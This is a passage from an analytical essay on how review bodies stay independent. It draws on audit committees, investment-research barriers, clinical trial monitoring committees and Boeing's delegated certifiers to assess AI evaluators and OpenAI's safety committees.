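- *Statistical controls.* Klein adjusted for size, debt, past losses and other features that affect both accruals and the make-up of committees. This works only for features that someone has measured, and a chief executive's honesty is not one of them.
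- *Changes within a company.* Comparing each company with itself, as the factory study did, removes only lasting differences. Whatever led a company to replace outside directors with insiders, such as a new and domineering chief executive, might also have changed its accounting.
- *Testing the rival explanation.* Agrawal and Chadha checked whether companies with a financial expert also had better operating results, as they should if good managers appoint experts. They found no such link, though profitable managers are not necessarily honest ones.
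- *Outside shocks.* A recession or a new law affects companies regardless of what they would have chosen.

Sarbanes-Oxley is such a shock, but its effect is hard to isolate. It applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, and it arrived together with a new public board to inspect audit firms, personal certification of accounts by chief executives, and the collapse of Andersen. Any of these could explain any improvement in accounts after 2002. Italy's towns received randomly assigned auditors at different times, which allowed a much cleaner comparison.

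### Fees for other work

Critics of the accounting profession had argued long before Enron that an auditor who also sells consulting to a client has too much to lose by upsetting that client. In 2000, the SEC began requiring companies to disclose both audit and consulting fees, which gave researchers the data to test whether the consulting fees affect the audit.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied 3,074 companies, where non-audit work made up 49% of the auditor's fees on average. Companies where that share was higher had larger abnormal accruals and were more likely to match or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts, which managers try hard not to miss. The auditor's total fees were not associated with accruals.

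Later researchers could not confirm the finding about accruals. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew adjusted for companies' performance, which affects accruals for innocent reasons. The link then held only for accruals that lowered profits, which may simply indicate cautious accounting. They also found no link with forecasts, and had no explanation for this.

Chung and Kallapur objected that the fee ratio ignores the size of the fees. An auditor who earns $100,000 for an audit and $200,000 for other work has the same ratio as one who earns $1 million and $2 million, though the second client brings in ten times as much. They instead compared each client's fees with the audit firm's total American revenue and with estimates of its local office's revenue, and found no relationship between either measure and abnormal accruals. The local result partly addresses the objection about partners who depend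 on one client.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested whether consulting fees made auditors more lenient. An auditor is supposed to issue a *going-concern* opinion when a company may not survive the coming year, but clients dislike these opinions because they can frighten off lenders. If the fees led to leniency, auditors who earned more of them should have issued fewer such opinions, other things equal. The study found no association between the fees and the opinions.

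The accruals result has held up poorly, so the simpler reading is that differences in consulting fees had little measurable effect. The two results could still both be true. A missed going-concern warning is easy to see once the company fails, and its investors can sue, so *q* and *P* are both high in the misreporting model. An optimistic estimate of how many customers will pay their bills is harder to challenge, so fees might influence it more.

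Auditors may still have been biased, because all of these studies compare auditors who were hired by the companies they audited. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, agents favoured their client even for a flat fee. If auditors do the same, they would be biased at every level of consulting income, and comparing fees would not reveal it. Some consulting may also improve the accounts. For example, a client should make fewer errors if its auditor installs a good inventory system.

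### Changing the auditor

Sarbanes-Oxley makes the leading partners rotate but lets a company keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Congress ordered a study of whether firms should rotate too, and in 2003 GAO concluded that compulsory rotation might not be the most efficient way to strengthen independence, because of its cost and the loss of knowledge about the client. Since 2016, the European Union has generally required listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

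In the earlier example of an auditor's learning curve, the audit firm spends $1 million on the first audit and $700,000 on each later one, and charges $800,000 a year. In the fourth year, a firm that expects to stay for 20 years has up to $1.6 million of future surplus to protect by keeping managers happy, while one that must leave after five has only $100,000. But changing auditors more often repeats the expensive first year, which raises the average yearly cost of an audit from $715,000 over 20 years to $760,000 over five. The new auditor also knows less about where to look.

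Harvey Pitt, then chair of the SEC, told Congress in 2002 that studies had found most frauds in the first two years of an auditor's relationship with a client. If fraud gets through because new auditors are inexperienced with the client, this counts against rotating audit firms. However, a company that plans to deceive investors also has a reason to replace a strict auditor first, in which case the planned fraud led to the change of auditor.

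Partner rotation is a compromise in which a new person examines the accounts while the firm keeps its files. The factory audits give it some indirect support, since teams with a returning member recorded fewer violations. But rotation does little about the firm's wish to keep the client, which the new partner shares.

### Did the law outrun its evidence?

Romano (2005), the best-known critic of Sarbanes-Oxley, argued in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* that Congress had ignored research suggesting that several of the act's main requirements would not work. Romano counted 16 studies of audit committees. Ten found no benefit from full independence, one had inconsistent results, and five found a benefit, but three of those five had serious flaws. Of 25 studies on non-audit services, 19 did not support the act's ban, and three of those 19 found that such services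 improved audits.

According to Romano, proposals for independent committees and a ban on consulting had circulated for years before Enron's collapse gave their supporters an opening. The accountants and business groups that would normally have contested the proposals had lost their influence. In 17 hearings and the debates that followed, members of Congress mentioned only one study of consulting fees, by Frankel and colleagues. Romano recommended making the law's requirements optional so that companies could find out which arrangements suited them.

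The criticism of the legislative process is convincing, but the count of committee studies is weaker evidence than it looks. Four of the ten negative studies measured company performance, such as share returns or profitability. A committee could make accounts more honest without making the business more profitable. Of the 12 studies of accounting quality, six found no benefit, five found a benefit and one had mixed results.

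Romano suggested that the few positive results could be flukes, since a test at the usual threshold finds a non-existent effect 5% of the time. If full independence had no effect and the 12 studies were separate tests, the chance of five or more positive results would be less than 1 in 1,000. Without the three studies Romano discarded as flawed, the chance of two or more positive results among the other nine would be about 7%. So the argument depends heavily on whether Romano was right to discard those three. Some of the negative studies were also too small to find much. One could use only 26 pairs of companies to compare the committees of fraudulent and honest companies.

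The case against the consulting ban is stronger, because the samples were larger and several teams re-examined the leading contrary result. Romano also cites a review of 126 audits by the Panel on Audit Effectiveness. In 37 of them, the auditor had also sold the client services other than tax work, and reviewers found no case where this had harmed the audit. But a self-regulatory body of the accounting profession had set up the panel, so the profession had a stake in the findings.

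Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, replied that the Act seemed to have improved how companies were governed, but accepted that nobody yet had definitive data on whether the benefits of some provisions exceeded their costs. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, also challenged the prevailing criticism. In a later response, *The Institutional Appetite for "Quack Corporate Governance"*, Davis (2015) found that institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds own a larger share of companies with strong internal governance, which includes having an independent board. Davis argues that lawmakers should give weight to the preferences of informed investors. Those investors may know something the studies missed. They may also be following each other or protecting themselves from blame, though Davis largely rejected these explanations. Share ownership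 is also weak evidence of whether a company's accounts are accurate.

The early studies examined who sat on the audit committee. Researchers had not yet studied the committee's new power to appoint the auditor or the new route for staff complaints. This is the most important gap in the debate because these provisions change the auditor's position much more directly than replacing the committee's last inside director does.

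### Who really negotiates with the auditor?

An audit committee of part-time directors may have the power to set the auditor's fee but leave the bargaining to the finance chief, whose staff work with the auditors throughout the year. Beck and Mauldin (2014), in *Who's Really in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, when companies wanted to cut costs. If the finance chief sets the fee, it should fall most at companies where the finance chief is powerful, whereas a committee that cares about audit quality should resist the cuts.

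Fees fell more at companies with powerful finance chiefs and less at companies with powerful audit committees, and each side mainly influenced the fee when the other was weak. Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees* summarised the study as showing that finance chiefs still dominate both the fee and the choice of auditor. This is too strong, since powerful committees did make a difference. But the results do mean that the same legal rule produces quite different arrangements in practice, and Beck and Mauldin warn that it may give investors a false sense of security.

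The recession makes this evidence better than a simple comparison of companies, because no company chose it. Companies with powerful audit committees may still have differed from the rest in other ways, since companies select their own directors and finance chiefs. A lower fee also does not necessarily mean a worse audit, because the auditor may have accepted a smaller profit for the same work.

Managers may also influence who joins the committee. Bedford (2023), in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts*, examines whether powerful chief executives keep accounting experts off it. Bedford argues that because an open refusal might attract criticism, these executives may instead prefer experts who have less experience, lower status or social ties to the chief executive. Earlier research associates such experts with weaker limits on earnings management. A qualified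 accountant who is a friend of the chief executive and has no consulting contract could pass every test in the federal rule and then help choose the auditor.

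## Information barriers between advice, sales and review

Unlike an audit committee, which puts different people in charge of the reviewer, an information barrier limits the influence of people in the reviewer's own firm who profit from a favourable report. Investment research offers unusually good evidence on how well these barriers work, because analysts publish their share recommendations and anyone can later check how the shares performed.

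### Leaks and pressure

Investment banks help companies sell new shares to investors, a service called underwriting. They also employ analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. The bankers learn secrets, such as a planned merger, that the bank's traders could exploit. Banks therefore set up barriers to stop leaks, restricting access to deal files and keeping bankers and traders apart.

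Preventing biased reports requires a barrier against pressure. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, quote a Morgan Stanley memo whose stated objective was that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". An analyst could obey this without seeing a confidential document. Michaely and Womack point out that close links between bankers and analysts can bias recommendations without breaching the traditional wall between them.

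A bank can have an excellent barrier against leaks and still publish biased research. Similarly, an AI evaluator that encrypts its clients' files can still produce biased reports if its sales director decides the testers' bonuses.

### Recommending the bank's own clients

In surveys from the 1990s, about 75% of executives whose companies were going public said a bank's research quality and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. Analysts who helped win this business commonly earned bonuses two to four times as large as those of other analysts.

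Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 new "buy" recommendations in the following year, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. They compared the shares' returns with those of companies of similar size.

| Period | Average return above similar-sized companies, recommended by lead underwriter | Average return above similar-sized companies, recommended by others |
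|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to 12 months later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client most wants help. Prices rose less when these recommendations appeared, which may mean investors trusted them less, though the difference was not statistically significant. Any discount investors applied was too small, because the shares went on to do much worse.

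Underwriters might employ worse analysts, so Michaely and Womack also compared each bank's recommendations of shares it had underwritten with its recommendations of other shares. At 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the recommendations of other shares did better. If both outcomes were equally likely at each bank, the chance of this happening at 12 or more banks would be about 0.6%. Similarly, the same audit firms in the Gujarat experiment reported differently under two systems.

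The cause of this pattern is less clear. Underwriters might know more about their clients, but Michaely and Womack found no evidence that their recommendations were more accurate, as that explanation would predict. Analysts who worked on a sale might sincerely overrate the company. A company might also choose a bank whose analyst already favors it, which is opinion shopping and requires no pressure on the analyst.

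Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals whether a conflict of interest or this kind of selection better explained the results, and 23 chose the conflict. This is weak support because the poll collected opinions and did not offer sincere overrating as an answer. The distinction between conflict and selection matters because even if a barrier stops bankers from pressuring analysts, a company can still read the analysts' published reports and hire the bank whose analyst is most enthusiastic.

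The comparison may also understate the problem. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that a bank may hope for business from companies that are not yet its clients. Some of the supposedly unaffiliated analysts may therefore have been under pressure too.

Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, defends the old arrangement. Companies selling shares risk legal liability for what they say, so good inside news can be costly to communicate. Spindler argues that a bank's favourable research conveyed such news credibly, and that promising such research also committed the bank to work harder for the company. The shares that underwriters recommended in Michaely and Womack's sample did badly, which fits the first argument poorly but does not test the second.

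### The settlement of 2003

In April 2003, ten large investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges by American regulators. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), regulators alleged that all ten let investment banking improperly influence their analysts from about mid-1999 to mid-2001. Regulators also accused three of the firms of issuing fraudulent research. The ten firms neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Two more firms settled in 2004.

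The SEC's *Addendum A* lists the new working rules that formed a barrier against pressure. Analysts and bankers had to have separate chains of command. Their department heads could share a boss only if that person had no direct responsibility for investment banking. Senior managers set the research budget without input from bankers, and a committee such as the board's audit committee checked the process each year.

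Bankers could not evaluate analysts or influence their pay. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on measures of quality and accuracy, such as how the recommended shares performed. The firm had to write down its criteria in advance and record the reasons for each decision, so that a later reviewer could see if an analyst had lost a bonus after criticising a client.

Analysts' pay could still depend on the profits of the whole firm, including its banking profits, but in a large bank this matters little. Suppose an underwriting deal earns $10 million in profit. An analyst who receives 1% of it gains $100,000. If the bank instead shares 30% of all profits equally among 20,000 employees, the same deal adds $150 to the analyst's pay. In the misreporting model, the part of *B* that comes from pay is then close to zero.

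The departments had to be physically separate, and the rules banned contact between them except in listed circumstances. A banker who wanted an analyst's opinion of a deal had to go through research managers or speak in front of a *chaperone* from the legal or compliance staff. The analyst could join a committee's discussion of whether to take on a deal, but the committee also had to offer a chance to speak without the deal's bankers in the room. If analysts discussed an offering with ten or more salespeople or investors, a chaperone had to attend and the firm had to keep a log.

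The settlement also addressed the risk that an analyst who could not criticise a client would stop writing about it. It gave bankers no say in which companies analysts covered, and it required a firm that stopped covering a company to publish a final report explaining why.

Regulators added other safeguards to the barrier. For five years, each firm had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms, and an independent consultant made the final decision on what to buy. The firms paid $432.5 million for this research but could not choose the supplier most favorable to them. They also had to publish their analysts' past ratings and price targets, which let investors check for bias themselves.

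### Whether recommendations changed

In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found that optimistic recommendations became less common after the settlement and related rules. Analysts whose firms had business ties to a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend it, but they were still reluctant to issue negative recommendations. This fits the experiment in which agents on a flat fee still favoured their side, because the barrier removed much of the pressure on analysts but they still knew who the bank's clients were.

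Recommendations also became less informative overall. Positive ones became more informative, as one would expect if analysts had stopped issuing them as favours, but neutral and negative ones became more common and less informative. One likely reason is that many firms replaced five-level rating scales with three-level ones. When a firm merges "strong buy" and "buy", investors can no longer tell them apart, however honest the analyst is. Separating analysts from bankers therefore may not have caused the loss of information.

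The barrier may not explain all of the fall in optimism. Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006) found in *Buys, Holds, and Sells* that the share of "buy" ratings had been falling since mid-2000, when technology shares were collapsing, almost three years before the settlement. They attribute part of the decline to a separate rule that made firms publish how many of their ratings were positive. Better evidence for the reforms is that the gap between affiliated and other analysts disappeared, because a falling market should have made both groups more cautious. Even so, the settlement, the new rules and the scandal all came within about two years, so nobody can say how much separating the departments contributed.

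### The rule now in force

The settlement's restrictions no longer apply. In December 2025, the SEC agreed to end those that remained (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025), and a federal court has since approved the change. The main rule still in force is *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* (2015), from FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. It requires barriers that protect analysts from "review, pressure or oversight" by bankers and others who might be biased, including sales staff. It leaves more of the design to each firm than the settlement did, and sets lighter requirements for firms that do little investment banking.

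| Part of the barrier | 2003 settlement | Current rule | Current rule, small banking business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for specific banking deals | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Bankers supervising analysts or influencing their pay | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Research budget | Set without bankers | Set without bankers | Firm decides |
| Yearly check on analysts' pay | By a board committee or similar group | By a committee that reports to the board | Firm decides |
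| Talks between analysts and bankers about deals | Through research managers or with a chaperone | Some banned, firm designs other safeguards | Firm must still protect analysts from pressure |
| Physical separation | Required | Firm decides | Firm decides |

The current rule also bans firms from retaliating against an analyst for an unfavourable report and from promising favourable research in exchange for business. A company may check the facts in parts of a draft report about itself, but may not see the summary, the rating or the price target. If the analyst wants to change the rating after this check, compliance staff must first approve a written justification, and the firm must keep the draft for three years.

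Arthur Levitt, a former chair of the SEC, criticised the end of the settlement, especially the loss of compulsory chaperoning. FINRA chief executive Cook replied in *Time to Move On* that the newer rule covers more than 250 firms besides the few still under the settlement. He also cited a 2014 share offering in which analysts at firms inside and outside the settlement improperly solicited business. Chaperoning had not prevented this, and FINRA punished both groups under its own rules.

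The case is weak evidence against chaperoning. It involved soliciting business from a company, whereas the dispute is about chaperones for talks between analysts and bankers. One case also cannot show how many improper conversations chaperoning deterred. Cook's point about coverage is stronger, since the settlement bound only firms that regulators had caught two decades earlier. However, Cook heads the organisation whose rule replaced the settlement, and so has a stake in the answer.

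FINRA may loosen the rule. Its October 2026 regulatory agenda lists a plan to "streamline" the research rules, and it was still gathering views on the plan after a roundtable in January. *Form Meets Function*, from the securities industry's trade association SIFMA, asks FINRA to replace some specific disclosures of conflicts with a standard warning that a firm may do business with the company. It argues that disclosing conflicts the analyst does not know about adds little protection. This argument is reasonable if an analyst's ignorance of a conflict prevents bias, but a standard warning gives readers no way to tell a firm with a large contract from one with none.

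### Audit firms that sell consulting

Accounting firms have a similar problem. Comparisons of clients that pay different consulting fees have found little measurable harm to audits, but consulting can also affect all of a firm's audits, and these comparisons would not reveal that. If consulting brings in most of the profit, the partners who run the firm may promote people who help to sell it, spend less on audits, and prefer not to antagonise potential consulting clients.

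In July 2020 Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors, published principles for the *operational separation* of the audit practices at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. The four firms agreed to implement them by June 2024. Each audit practice stays within its firm but has a board with a majority of independent members and produces its own profit and loss account. When auditors use a tax or technology specialist from elsewhere in the firm, the audit practice must pay a fair price.

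Under the FRC's principles, audit partners' total pay should also not persistently exceed the audit practice's profit. If a practice makes £80 million in profit but its partners receive £100 million, the other £20 million comes from consulting and other services, which gives the auditors a personal interest in keeping those businesses happy. If the gap persisted, the firm would have to raise audit profits or reduce the partners' pay. Partners might respond by cutting the cost of audits, so the principles also tie their rewards to audit quality.

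The FRC monitors the separation and inspects a sample of audits every year. In 2019–20 its inspectors judged about two-thirds of the audits they sampled at the largest firms to be good or to need only limited improvement, and by 2022–23 about three-quarters. The improvement is encouraging but hard to attribute to the separation, because the four firms were still completing it, the FRC had imposed heavy fines in those years, and firms had dropped some of their riskier clients. Inspection grades also do not measure whether anyone put pressure on the auditor.

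Selling the consulting business would remove the conflict more completely. EY planned to do this worldwide but gave up in April 2023. A central dispute was how to divide its tax experts, who sell advice but also help auditors check companies' tax figures.

### Evaluators that also advise AI companies

Suppose an AI company pays an evaluation firm with ten employees $500,000 to help design its safeguards, then hires the same firm to test whether they work. If the firm reports a harsh finding, it could lose its next advisory contract, and it would embarrass its own advisers who helped design the safeguards.

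An information barrier could reduce the pressure from the contract, but not the embarrassment of criticising a colleague's design. Even if the advisers and testers never spoke, the testers would know that the design came from their own organisation. The simplest remedy is for an evaluator not to test anything it helped to build, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act limits what auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

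A barrier might be enough if the advice concerned something else, such as staff training, but a ten-person firm can maintain only parts of one. FINRA's exemption is a useful guide to which parts. It covers firms that, averaged over three years, managed no more than ten banking deals a year and earned no more than $5 million a year from them. These firms do not need separate supervision, a separate research budget or a pay committee. They must still protect analysts from pressure, and the bans on retaliation, promises of favourable research and pay for specific deals apply in full.

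A small evaluator can keep similar promises cheaply:

- It can bar bonuses that depend on a particular client or finding, and write down its criteria for pay in advance.
- It can log every conversation about an evaluation with the client's managers or its own sales staff, and have a second person present.
- It can restrict access to test results until the report is final, and let the client check facts without seeing the conclusion.
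- It can keep all drafts, so that an outsider could later see whether a finding softened and when.

Separate chains of command are much harder to set up, because one founder probably runs both businesses. A separate budget is also much harder if income from advice funds the testing. The firm is unlikely to have a full-time compliance officer. It could hire an outside lawyer to read the logs, but the same founder would choose and pay the lawyer.

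Sharing profits across the whole firm also protects a small evaluator less than it protects a bank. If the advisory contract earns $100,000 in profit and the staff share 30% of it equally, each gains $3,000, which is 20 times what the analyst received from a deal 100 times as profitable. Two or three of them might also lose their jobs if the firm lost $500,000 of revenue. The testers would know this without anyone telling them, so restricting conversation would not help.

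Disclosure has a similar limit. Under FINRA's rule, research reports must show, for each of the ratings "buy", "hold" and "sell", what share of the companies were recent banking clients. When a firm has issued hundreds of ratings, readers can spot if it never criticises its clients. An evaluator that has tested four AI models, two of them for advisory clients, has too few results for such a comparison.

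A small evaluator that wants to be independent would therefore do better not to sell advice to companies it tests. Readers can check whether it sells such advice more easily than they can check how well an internal barrier works. Advising one AI company while testing a rival avoids the direct conflict, but the evaluator would again hold secrets from both companies that could leak. It could also have a reason to be too harsh on the company it tests. A large consulting firm can afford proper separation, but outsiders would have to trust its account of how well the barrier works unless someone independent inspects it.

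### What a barrier costs

A strict ban on contact would also keep useful facts from reviewers, such as a designer's remark that a safeguard works only in English.

Such drawbacks can lead regulators to relax the rules, as happened with the banks. Before a share sale, bankers and analysts both question the company to check what it tells investors. At first the settlement kept them apart, so companies had to answer many of the same questions twice. In 2010 a court allowed joint sessions in some circumstances if a chaperone attended. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, expected this to produce better-informed discussion as well as less duplication (*Modifications to Global Research Settlement Pave Way for Chaperoned Research*). The banks later objected to chaperoning too. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025),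 they argued that the newer rule permits harmless conversations as long as firms manage conflicts effectively.

For AI evaluations, a reasonable compromise is to restrict what testers discuss with people outside their team instead of banning contact. Testers could ask engineers and their own firm's advisers any factual question and keep a record of the answers. Until the report was final, they would not discuss with anyone outside the team how serious a finding was or what the report should conclude. An engineer could still describe the system in a flattering way, but testers with access to the system could check the description against it.

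Separation can also remove the money that pays for the review. Cook cites a 2022 SEC staff study that found that analysts were covering fewer companies, particularly small ones, for a variety of reasons. Research that cannot help win banking business needs another source of income, and research on a small company may not have one. An evaluator that gives up advisory work faces the same problem, because advisory fees may have been paying for tests that no client would fund.

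## Reviewers with the power to stop a decision

A company that dislikes a reviewer's report can still launch on the planned day, even if an independent committee chose the reviewer and a barrier kept sales staff away. If the reviewer has a blocking role, the launch cannot go ahead until the reviewer consents.

The power to stop a decision matters even when the company believes the reviewer's report. Suppose an early launch is worth $40 million to the company, and a tester finds a 10% chance that the model will cause $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of any damage, its own expected loss is $10 million, so a company that cares only about profit launches anyway. More evidence would not change its decision, because it already accepts the tester's correct estimate of the risk. A reviewer who counted all the damage and could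 refuse consent would stop the launch.

A cautious reviewer may use the power to stop a decision too often, because people blame reviewers more readily for an accident than for a delay. When that happens, customers lose a useful product.

### What makes the power real

A reviewer with the power to stop a decision needs a rule for when to use it. A safety officer who may stop a launch "if necessary" has to start an argument every time, usually days before the promised date. Suppose the company instead agrees in advance not to release a model if outside experts call more than 1% of its answers dangerous. If the experts call 4 out of 200 answers dangerous, that is 2%, so the launch stops. Outsiders who know the rule can also tell when the officer should have acted and did not.

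The reviewer also needs information that does not pass through the interested party. An officer who learns about test results from the executive who promised the launch date will rarely have grounds to stop the launch.

Protection from dismissal matters more for a reviewer who can block a decision than for one who only advises, because a company gains more by replacing a reviewer who can block it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, says that a bank should remove its chief risk officer only with the board's approval and should disclose the removal publicly. European Union law forbids an organisation to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job. In the misreporting model, keeping one's post is part of *B*, the benefit of pleasing the client, so these rules reduce *B*.

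Finally, someone should be able to overrule a reviewer's mistaken refusal. But if the chief executive can do so with a phone call, the reviewer's role is only advisory. It is better to specify who may overrule the reviewer and require that person to send written reasons to someone outside management.

### Committees that watch clinical trials

In most large drug trials, neither the patients, their doctors, nor the sponsor (usually the company that makes the drug) know who is taking the drug. A *data monitoring committee*, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, is responsible for noticing before the trial ends if the drug is killing people.

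A statistician who has no other part in the trial splits the results by treatment and sends them to the committee. The sponsor's staff can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, but they leave before the committee discusses which group is doing better. This reverses the usual position of reviewer and company, because the committee sees crucial evidence that the company does not.

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual threshold wrongly finds one 5% of the time. With five equally spaced looks at the same threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Investigators therefore choose a *stopping rule* before the trial begins. The O'Brien–Fleming rule keeps the total at 5% by requiring very strong evidence early on. With five looks, the first result must be so extreme that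 it would occur in only about one in 200,000 trials of a useless drug, while the threshold at the last look is about 4%. The Pocock rule uses the same threshold of about 1.6% at every look, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to show an effect at the last one.

Committees usually accept weaker evidence when recommending that a trial stop for harm than when recommending that it stop for benefit. They can also recommend ending a trial that has little chance of producing a useful answer. The rules guide their judgement but don't replace it, because nobody can list every possible side effect in advance.

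The sponsor normally appoints and pays the committee's members, though in publicly funded trials the funding agency often chooses them. The US Food and Drug Administration advises sponsors to avoid members with serious conflicts of interest. The committee usually only recommends, and the sponsor decides.

Even so, the recommendation can be very hard to refuse. On 2 December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of the heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients told Pfizer that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. With groups of equal size, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib, and its chief executive had praised it to investors two days earlier. The company stopped the trial and abandoned the drug within a day. Its shares fell about 11% when markets reopened.

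Pfizer was formally free to continue, but it would have been giving patients a drug after a written warning that the drug might be killing them. The trial's doctors, hospital ethics committees and the regulator could each have intervened, and lawyers for the patients' families would eventually have found the warning. Advice works almost like a veto when ignoring it is so visible and has such serious consequences. An AI company that overrules its safety staff usually faces no such consequences, because few people outside the company learn what the advice was.

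A monitoring committee with its own access to the data can also expose selective reporting. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The trial's monitoring committee told the company and the US agency overseeing the committee that the figure relied on outdated data, and the agency made the complaint public. Within days AstraZeneca published a new figure of 76%, a small change that only someone who had seen the newer results could have asked for.

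Letting the sponsor appoint the committee is a weakness, because a member who hopes to serve on the sponsor's next trial has some reason to be agreeable. We can't tell from famous cases like torcetrapib how often committees hesitate. This kind of review also works best when the outcome is easy to count, such as patient deaths. It is harder to apply to AI models because experts can disagree about whether an answer was dangerous.

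### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Boeing's experience suggests that formal power to refuse approval is not enough when the interested party controls the reviewer's career. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

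These employees decide whether a design document or test result meets the safety rules, and can withhold approval if it does not. The FAA once selected them individually. Under rules the FAA adopted in 2005 and applied to Boeing from 2009, Boeing selected, paid and supervised them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. A September 2020 report by the US House of Representatives' transport committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test, although some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA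 knew about it.

The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees, conducted during the aircraft's certification. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators found similar signs of pressure and linked them to conflicting priorities. Neither finding shows that pressure led a particular employee to approve something unsafe, and people who felt pressured may have been more likely to answer the survey. But the power to block a decision is only useful if the reviewer can refuse under pressure, and the survey gives some reason to doubt that all of these employees could.

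Managers can also overrule a reviewer's refusal. The House inquiry found that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including in a dispute over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. The managers may have had defensible reasons, since experts can ask for more than the rules require. The problem was that Boeing could appeal to the managers more easily than the public could.

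Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it and provide advisers outside the company whom these employees can consult. Managers who interfere with them face fines. Boeing also changed how it manages them. An expert panel set up under the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and whom to lay off first.

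In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it began sharing this work with Boeing again, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. If the FAA recorded defects the same way throughout, it could compare what its own inspectors and Boeing's found in similar aircraft, much as researchers in Gujarat compared the same audit firms under two systems.

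### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI has one review body inside management and another on its board, with very different powers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, assigns the internal Safety Advisory Group to judge a model's dangerous abilities and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group for one-year terms and makes every final launch decision. Leadership can also decide without consulting the group, which cannot "filibuster". The group therefore only advises, and its members depend on the people they advise for reappointment.

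The Safety and Security Committee comes closer to having the power to block a decision. When it began in 2024, its members included chief executive Sam Altman and several of his senior staff, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Altman left the committee within months, and OpenAI announced in *Update on safety and security practices* that the committee would become an independent body of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

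The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a company controlled by a nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the conditions on which the state agreed not to object. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority.

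The chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives any safety information the board receives. This is better than relying on executives' briefings, but it doesn't reveal what executives never tell the board. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A part-time director would struggle to check 200 answers, let alone the logs of thousands of AI agents.

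Most members also serve on the company's board. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two nonprofit directors, including Kolter, must not serve on the company's board. In September 2026, OpenAI had about a month left to name the second.

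There is some record of the committee using its power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Kolter also said that its requests for more data had delayed other launches, and reported no pushback. This is more than any other leading AI company has disclosed about such a body. But Kolter is describing the success of his own committee. Outsiders also don't know which models it delayed or why, so they cannot tell whether it acted in the cases that mattered most.

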